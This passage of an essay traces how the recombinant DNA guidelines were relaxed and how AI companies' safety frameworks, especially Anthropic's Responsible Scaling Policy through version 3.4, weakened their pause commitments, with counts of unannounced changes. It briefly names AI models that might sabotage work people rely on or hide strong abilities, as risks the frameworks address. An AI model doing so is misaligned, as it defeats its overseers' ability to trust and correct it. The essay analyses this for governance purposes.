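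Much of that evidence arrived within three years. In 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not realistically be turned into an epidemic germ. Other biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so such a gene was less likely to work in a bacterium by accident.

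The most direct test came from Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH. They chose polyoma because very small doses of the virus infect mice, which gave them a good chance of detecting any spread of viral genes from bacteria to an animal. Working in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, their team put the virus's DNA into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Some preparations of the cloned DNA did infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. The team published the results in 1979.

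NIH relaxed the guidelines in steps. A revision at the end of 1978 exempted some low-risk experiments and lowered the containment for many others. In 1980 NIH moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level, and in 1982 it simplified the rules again. That year it also considered making the guidelines voluntary, but kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded.

Three arrangements help explain why this was mostly learning. NIH had a standing body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, whose job included revising the rules, so nobody had to wait for a crisis or a lawsuit. Impact statements had no real equivalent, because judges reviewed one document at a time and had no authority to ask whether the whole procedure still worked. NIH also published its reasons. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued a long explanation with the 1976 guidelines, and after 1978 major changes required public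 notice and a chance to comment. Most importantly, researchers tested whether mice would catch polyoma from the bacteria. If they had caught it, relaxing the rules would have been very hard to defend.

Critics disputed the evidence and objected to who was judging it. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the polyoma experiments had left important risks untested, and gave the positive results more weight than NIH did. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that biologists had narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, then used a reassuring answer to loosen controls more widely. NIH was promoting the research it regulated, and companies were racing to sell the results. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, enlarged the committee and added members from outside the field, which reduced but did not remove this conflict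 of interest.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later made the opposite complaint, that the rules had been an expensive response to an imaginary danger. But in 1974 nobody had done the experiments that would have shown this, so a temporary restriction was reasonable at the time. Wright's objection is more serious, because the case for relaxing the rules was strong for K-12 but weaker for other organisms, and weaker still for releasing modified microbes outdoors.

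NEPA affected the guidelines at both of these points. In 1978 a resident of the town next to Fort Detrick sued under the act to stop the polyoma experiment, but a judge refused to block it. If he had blocked it, the procedure would have prevented the best available test of the danger. In 1985 an appeals court upheld an order against an NIH-approved outdoor trial of modified bacteria, because NIH had not properly examined how far the bacteria might spread. Judge Wright, who had decided *Calvert Cliffs*, wrote the opinion. The trial went ahead in 1987, after further review.

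## What did the authors of responsible scaling policies intend?

The scientists at Asilomar expected their precautions to change with later evidence, and the people who designed the first AI safety frameworks in 2023 expected the same of theirs. But when Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, people argued mostly about what the company had originally promised. The designers recorded some of their purposes in 2023, but others appear only in their later writing.

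### What METR proposed

METR developed the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" with Holden Karnofsky and described it in a blog post in September 2023. ("Scaling" means training larger models with more computing power.) Under such a policy, a developer would state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing without better ones would be too dangerous. METR also wanted each developer to say whether it was prepared to pause if its protections fell behind.

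METR recognized that careful companies might slow down while careless ones kept going, and suggested that policies could include an exception for this. A company might in some cases continue its own work if it thought its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted every other way of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

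Looking back in 2026, Karnofsky listed three goals for the policies. He wanted to press companies to build safeguards, since a company that has publicly said a model is unsafe without some protection will be embarrassed if that protection isn't ready in time. He wanted a testbed for regulation, because legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. And he wanted people to reach a shared understanding of the risks by connecting test results to specific ways a model could cause harm. He added that a large voluntary pause, with no regulation behind it, had never been a core goal.

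The record from the time supports much of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. METR's exception shows that the designers did not want to make careful companies fall behind in all circumstances. The remark about pausing is harder to reconcile with METR's post, which asked companies to be ready to pause. Both are probably true, because the threat of a pause set a deadline for the safeguards, and the designers hoped companies would meet it and never have to pause.

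### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's first version, also from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the containment levels for biological laboratories. ASL-2 covered the models of the day and ASL-3 more dangerous ones. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic said in its announcement that the system implicitly required a temporary pause in training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

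Anthropic (2026) has since described its original aims in much the same terms as Karnofsky, but added that it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would feel they had to match its safeguards. It also knew that one company probably could not meet the requirements at the highest levels, such as stopping misuse by governments. It hoped that by the time models reached those levels, the danger would be plain to everyone and governments would help.

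In its first policy, Anthropic promised not to go beyond a certain point without safeguards that it suspected it could not build alone. The plan depended on political help that nobody had agreed to provide.

### How the escape clause grew

Anthropic's policy also had an exception, which widened with each major version. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, quote its wording from the first two versions.

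| Text | When the company could relax its safeguards | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Rivals' work is unacceptably dangerous and nothing else has stopped it | Tell staff, the board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic's version 1, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent | Consult governments and publish its case as far as possible |
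| Anthropic's version 2, 2024 | A rival passes one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

The emergency in version 1 is something like a rogue state on the verge of disaster. Version 2 covers a much more ordinary event, another company releasing a powerful model with weaker protections. This was a material change by Zhu's criteria because it altered the trigger for the whole set of commitments.

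Readers could easily have missed the clause, which Anthropic put in a footnote. The changelog for version 2, which describes the changes Anthropic considered most notable, covers evaluation schedules, buffers and reporting but not the wider exception. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the new version as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

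Anthropic published no reason for the change, so it looks like dilution. Anthropic could have defended it, since version 1 was stricter than METR had recommended and version 2 moved closer to METR's original idea. But version 2 left out METR's condition that the company must first have tried everything else. The change came sixteen months before the one that caused the controversy.

### What version 3.0 replaced

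Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped the language that had committed it to pause and divided the old requirements into two columns. One lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other lists what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

| If a model can … | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
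|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Help expert teams make new and far worse ones | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security against state-level thieves |
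| Sabotage work that people rely on it for | Report on its abilities, its tendencies and how staff monitor it | Make a strong argument that it will not do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automate AI research | Carry out security research, log all critical development work and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument covering hostile states, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

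Before 2026, much of what is now in the right-hand column was binding on Anthropic, subject to the escape clause. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from more modest safeguards and will raise them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all the protections it already had in place, but it now promises less for later models.

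Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will hold back a model that can automate research if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, and will keep holding it back until it either can argue that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and it cannot yet match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought these commitments had little upside or downside.

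### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Karnofsky thought the old policy was meant to do three jobs at once: describe what a safe industry would look like, give the public an account of the risks, and set targets for Anthropic's own staff. The recommendations now do the first job, and Anthropic created two new documents for the others.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates, which the company grades itself on. The goals are not commitments, but Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it has failed to meet them. Karnofsky compares this to running, where someone trying to beat their own best time will probably run faster than someone trying to break the world record.

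The early results are decent but hard to interpret. By April 2026 Anthropic had met one of its original goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects. A company fully controls whether it launches a project, so this is weak evidence that the Roadmap makes anyone work harder. Another goal is a better example. Anthropic aimed to find ways round its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find them. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and completed the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. This goal required Anthropic to solve a real research problem and test the result, although Anthropic ran the test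 itself.

Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover every public model, along with unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally if those pose significantly greater risks. Each report must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic concludes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its rivals would anyway, it must explain how its models compare with theirs and what it has done to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors, must then approve the report.

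METR asked for something similar in 2023, when it wanted a company using the exception to admit openly that its work was not safe. But METR imagined that admission as an alarming event, and Anthropic has made it a section of a regular report. Williams and Freund doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable would cause anything like the reaction that a pause would.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August now structures its section on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, like a safety case. There it argues for a series of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, then lists ways the argument could be wrong and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. With this format, outsiders can and do dispute individual steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers METR's questions about the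 methodology.

Independent review is the weak point. Version 3.0 requires it only when a report both covers a model that can automate research and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Karnofsky says there are hardly any suitable reviewers, partly because so many people in AI safety know Anthropic's staff socially or might hope for their donations. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such reviewers by committing to use them, and that until then it is judging its own work.

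### Why Anthropic said it changed course

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models existed by the time the trial finished. Evidence this unclear would not persuade other companies or governments to act.

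American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the expected help was not coming. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Mahoney and Thelen's theory predicts that a company in this position would choose such a redefinition, which they call conversion. Anthropic deserves some credit for rejecting it, because outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition much harder to notice.

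Its main argument for dropping the pause is that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If the careful ones stopped, careless competitors would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

Much depends on how others would respond to a pause. Karnofsky expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He also thought that a proposal to end the race is most credible when it comes from the company in the lead. Critics answered that nobody could expect a consensus to form before Anthropic had made any sacrifice to create one. They thought the company should have raised the alarm when models began to approach the thresholds, but it rewrote the policy instead. Neither side had much evidence,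 because no leading developer had ever tried a pause.

The defenders also describe the problem in conflicting ways. Anthropic calls it a collective action problem, which usually means that everyone would prefer joint restraint if they could trust one another. Karnofsky doesn't think that fits, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If he is right, better promises between companies won't help and only regulation will. For this reason, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic should be campaigning much harder for strong rules. Nine months later, Amodei (2026) moved in that direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI development.

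### Did Anthropic break its promises?

The critics' best evidence is what Anthropic and its staff said before the change. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic referred to an implicit requirement to pause. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, publicly defended responsible scaling policies as "pauses done right". In the 2024 announcement, Anthropic wrote of maintaining the commitment. As late as May 2025, in version 2.2, it called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

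Karnofsky's defence is that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and always included language about what it might do if competitors did not follow. But he accepts that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had followed the policy closely, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. But he preferred an open announcement to a quiet change just before a release. He pointed out that critics wanted the company to face the consequences of having said it would stop, and that hardly any wanted it to stop purely because it had said so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, claimed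 to have expected this. Readers who looked for a written prediction could not find one, though one person remembered him saying something similar to Anthropic staff in 2024.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. The company wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". That is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the people relying on the promise wanted it only for the time when pausing would be hard.

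The timing also looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. On the other hand, Karnofsky had been arguing for the rewrite since February 2025, so his proposal, like Nitze's case for rearmament, predated the event that may have helped it pass. Anthropic also published a report on the new model's potential for sabotage, even though the model had not crossed the threshold.

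Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and fall behind as a result. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was always small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never believed that Anthropic would pause. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and they thought Anthropic could have promised to do more on its own, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff.

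### Dilution, learning or a misreading?

The changes in version 3.0 have to be judged separately, because they serve different recorded purposes.

Replacing scattered assessments with regular Risk Reports looks like learning, because the reports better serve the goal of shared understanding. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so staff had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, although he does not think it led to unreasonable decisions. People have less reason to understate the risk when a report only has to describe it. The reports also cover unreleased models, which matters more as companies use those models for more of their work.

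Dropping the pause is different because the new policy no longer guarantees that the risk from Anthropic's own models will stay acceptable, which was the purpose Anthropic recorded in 2025. The change would count as learning only if there were evidence that the old commitment served that purpose badly, and not all of the reasons Anthropic gave are new. RAND published its judgement about security in May 2024, five months before version 2. Karnofsky writes that even in 2023 he thought complete protection from state attackers was unachievable if powerful AI came soon, and assumed that people would eventually "figure something out". He also says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

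The ambiguity of the tests was new, at least in its extent. Whether it justifies dropping the pause depends on how one treats uncertainty. Not knowing whether a model is dangerous would normally be a reason for more caution. But if the tests can't settle the question for years, a strict rule means stopping for years because a model might be dangerous, while competitors continue. That is a reasonable objection to the old rule, though mainly one about competition. Dropping the pause was dilution when judged by the purpose Anthropic recorded, even if it was the right decision. The case for calling it dilution is weaker under METR's proposal, which never expected careful companies to stop while others overtook them.

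Karnofsky says he always saw the first policy as a draft, and complains that people came to treat it as a "sacred cow", so that any loosening looked dishonourable. He is describing drift by hardening, in which a provisional policy comes to be treated as fixed. He has some support, because Anthropic called the policy a living document and revised it several times. But outsiders got the strict reading from the company's own announcements, while the exception was in a footnote. Some people inside the company read the policy strictly too. Karnofsky describes colleagues who tried to plan for ASL-4 as if they would really have to meet it, and if they had all considered the rule provisional, it would not have distorted their work in the way he complains of.

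George Kennan thought officials had stretched his idea of containment into something larger and more forceful than he meant, while Karnofsky thinks readers took his idea too strictly. Both wrote texts that allowed the reading they disliked, and neither did enough to correct it while it was spreading. Karnofsky has the better record, because METR published the exception in 2023 and he discussed it again in his 2024 primer, whereas Kennan never sent his reply to Lippmann.

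Karnofsky also had more power than Kennan, who by 1950 could only write memoranda against what Nitze's group was doing. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the revision. His account of the original aims is therefore unusually well informed, but it is also convenient for him because it supports the change he was making. Kennan's memoirs raise the same problem. Anthropic's documents from the time show that the company wanted both credit for a firm commitment and room to get out of it.

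### The thresholds after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and two thresholds changed substantially. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

The threshold for automating AI research has been the hardest to define. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity is a much lower bar, because twice the effort does not usually bring twice the results. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress.

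Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that progress accelerates dramatically, to double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

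The company gives an example of doubling. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the effective scale of their models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Version 3.4 also settles a case that earlier versions left open. Suppose progress would have slowed sharply, perhaps because chips ran short, but AI tools did so much of the research that the overall pace held steady. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives no particular reason to expect that. This is a fair reading of the purpose, but if the chip shortage then ended, progress could speed up very quickly at a company that was already relying on AI for most of its research.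 Until then, the stricter plans for this threshold might not apply.

Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The model must now do more, standing in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. But version 3.3 also lowers the required harm to consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic says only that the new wording follows the real threat more closely, so it is hard to tell whether the threshold is now easier or harder to cross overall.

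The other amendments also strengthen the policy in some ways and weaken it in others. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, which partly answers the complaint about self-grading. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose where it has removed material from the public report, but it also ended the promise to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees will see the complete report, and the rest will get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic says it made this change because some of the material is secret and the company has grown.

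In version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause even when not required to. The current version adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. In its Roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Just before the company's stock market flotation in November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was still "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers needed to slow down. He added that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the rules he was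 proposing.

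## How have the published frameworks changed since 2023?

Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its policy at length, and people who had followed the policy for years criticized the explanation in detail. Most revisions of AI safety frameworks get far less attention. In September 2026 Zhu compared old and new versions commitment by commitment to find out what companies had changed and how much they had disclosed. About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them out of the framework. Readers could not have identified most of the changes from the companies' explanations.

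### How Zhu counted

Zhu collected the frameworks and every changelog, announcement and redline. Five of the twelve developers had published only one version. The other seven had made 19 revisions in total, and Zhu traced twelve of these in full. Of the seven remaining revisions, five were Anthropic's and came with a redline, which already shows every change.

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement that the company will, aims to or may do something. Zhu matched each one to its counterpart in the next version and recorded whether it had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. New commitments went in a separate category. This produced 710 entries, with a commitment counted again each time the company revised the framework. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker.

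Zhu then classified every material change by what someone would learn from the company's account of the revision alone. A change was announced if the company gave its direction, partly announced if the company mentioned the subject but not the direction, and silent if the company didn't mention the subject at all. For example, Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework, and in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. This change was partly announced, because Microsoft's changelog described it as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" without saying that the interval had doubled.

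The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways:

- Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its framework between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and made 27 silently. The rate of unannounced changes is 67% on a strict count, which includes the partly announced changes, and 31% on a lenient count, which includes only the silent ones.

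Zhu was fairly generous about what counts as announced. Anthropic dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Its announcement didn't mention that promise, but Zhu counted the change as announced because the company said it was loosening commitments of this general kind. Anthropic also described its new schedule of Risk Reports without saying that it had dropped an older rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective scale. Zhu counted that change as partly announced. The company said nothing about ending its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

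Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words, but it mostly explained why the policy had changed. Readers who wanted to know exactly what had changed had to compare the two versions themselves. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions but not for this one, its largest.

### The results

| Revision | Weaker, removed or moved | Stronger | New | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
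|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
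| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–26) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across the eight revisions that came with some explanation, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. These figures exclude xAI, which never explained a revision. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

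Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and a small xAI revision in December 2025, in which most of these changes strengthened the commitments.

The finding that 75% of changes weaken a commitment leaves out 173 new commitments, about a third of them from Meta. Counting every new commitment as a strengthening would lower the share of weakenings to 48%, but that is too generous to the companies, since some of the new commitments are only statements that they may do something. Still, several frameworks have grown much longer while loosening their existing commitments, and readers could easily take the 75% figure to mean that the frameworks have been shrinking.

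Companies were also less open about weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the subject of a change about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to identify the change itself when it loosened a commitment. The clearest example is Google DeepMind, which identified none of the 17 weakenings in version 3.0 of its framework and none of the six in version 3.1, but identified eight of the ten strengthenings in version 3.1.

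The evidence for this difference is moderate. In a standard test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the test assumes that every change is independent, and the same few people probably wrote up all the changes in a revision. The pattern also holds in seven of the eight revisions, though some of those comparisons rest on only two or four strengthenings, and Anthropic's first revision shows the opposite. Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, because people who had merely lost track of the details would be no more likely to lose track of weakenings than strengthenings. Another possible explanation is that the people who write changelogs are proud of the new material and write about that.

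### What the changes look like

| Revision | Earlier version | Later version | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | "commit to pause the scaling" if safety procedures fall behind | "act promptly to reduce interim risk" | Nothing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks it is warranted, "when available and feasible" | Nothing |
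| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts will test the safeguards | xAI "may also provide" outside experts with unredacted publications | No account of the revision |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Exactly this change |

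OpenAI announced its best-known change. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

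Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a sentence in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next sentence of the announcement lists all the conditions for doing so. They are stricter than those in Anthropic's exception from six months earlier, which did not require Anthropic to remain more protective than the rival. But it is easy to be more protective than a developer with almost no safeguards. And once that developer's model is available to everyone, OpenAI can more easily argue that its own release adds little to the overall risk.

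OpenAI also added a footnote that Zhu classes as a silent weakening. Under it, if a model falls below the "High" threshold, smaller or modified models made from it ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. This is probably sensible most of the time, but staff may not look very hard for exceptions because the footnote leads them to expect none.

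Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, but it made the threshold for automating AI research vaguer. It replaced "twice the rate of 2020–2024" with "historical rates", which could refer to almost any period. The old rate was hard to measure, but people could at least argue about whether a model had reached it. Perhaps more importantly, the threshold now applies only to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development this much, rather than one that "can or has been used" to do so. A company that waits for the acceleration to happen loses much of the warning that a threshold is supposed to provide. Google DeepMind does say that it applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold, which reduces the problem.

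Stelling and colleagues found more changes of this kind in the same revision. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety cases "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models, but now says they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who is supposed to decide. It also began allowing comparisons with competitors' models in decisions about whether a release is acceptable.

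Google DeepMind's version 3.1, released in April 2026, added a set of lower capability levels to track. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall, despite a thin section on governance. Version 3.1 was the company's only revision without a press release, but it had the lowest silent revision rate of the eight because Google DeepMind put a short list of changes in the document itself.

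xAI's changes are the hardest to defend. In its February 2025 draft, the company committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August it only "may notify" them, and the commitment to outside testing had gone. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final version in August had no such thresholds. The February document was labelled a draft, so xAI was entitled to change it. But a company that removes a limit the month after releasing a model that exceeds it ought to say why.

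In June 2026 xAI also dropped a numerical limit on dishonesty that required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. That was a very low standard, and dropping it probably makes nobody less safe. Its one merit was that outsiders could check it, which they can't do with the general language that replaced it.

Meta changed its default from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", a smaller change than the wording suggests. The earlier version also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one still forbids release until they have. Meta made two less noticeable edits in March 2025, when it replaced the file on its website without changing the version number. One narrowed the whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way,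 mostly to fix typos and broken links.

### Promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Its panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey.

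Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The finding about pauses is also less of a joint verdict than it appears, because the institute's detailed results attribute the points about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a single reviewer. Still, anyone can check the finding against the frameworks, and it mostly holds up, although the four companies did quite different things.

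Anthropic openly removed its promise in February 2026, having already softened it in 2024 without saying so. OpenAI weakened its promise but did not remove it. Under its framework, OpenAI must still "halt further development" of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has worked out what safeguards the model needs, but it can now lower the level of those safeguards in response to competitors' behaviour. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Meta's change concerned release, not development. The reviewer thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments, but the new provision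 on competitors would not by itself justify so harsh a judgement.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other in 2026, provided that well-funded developers in several countries, including China, all stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. Neither offered to pause before the others did. A commitment to pause that used to depend on what the company's own model could do now depends mainly on what other companies agree to do.

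The reviewers still gave Anthropic's safety framework the best grade of the nine companies, a B-minus. Anthropic ranked first despite retreating a long way from its earlier commitments because the other companies had never promised as much.

### How strong were the commitments to begin with?

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, if the company did not mention it, to 100%, if the company met it in an exemplary way. Firm promises scored higher than statements that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

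These scores are low, but they are measured against a standard that older industries took decades to reach. It is fairer to compare companies with what their competitors have already promised. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying the best of its competitors' commitments. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined score was 75% and the median was 20%. Most companies have no executive responsible for risk and no internal audit of it, although both are routine in banking.

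The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document gets a low score. SaferAI, the authors' organisation, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, so it doesn't reflect the 2026 changes.

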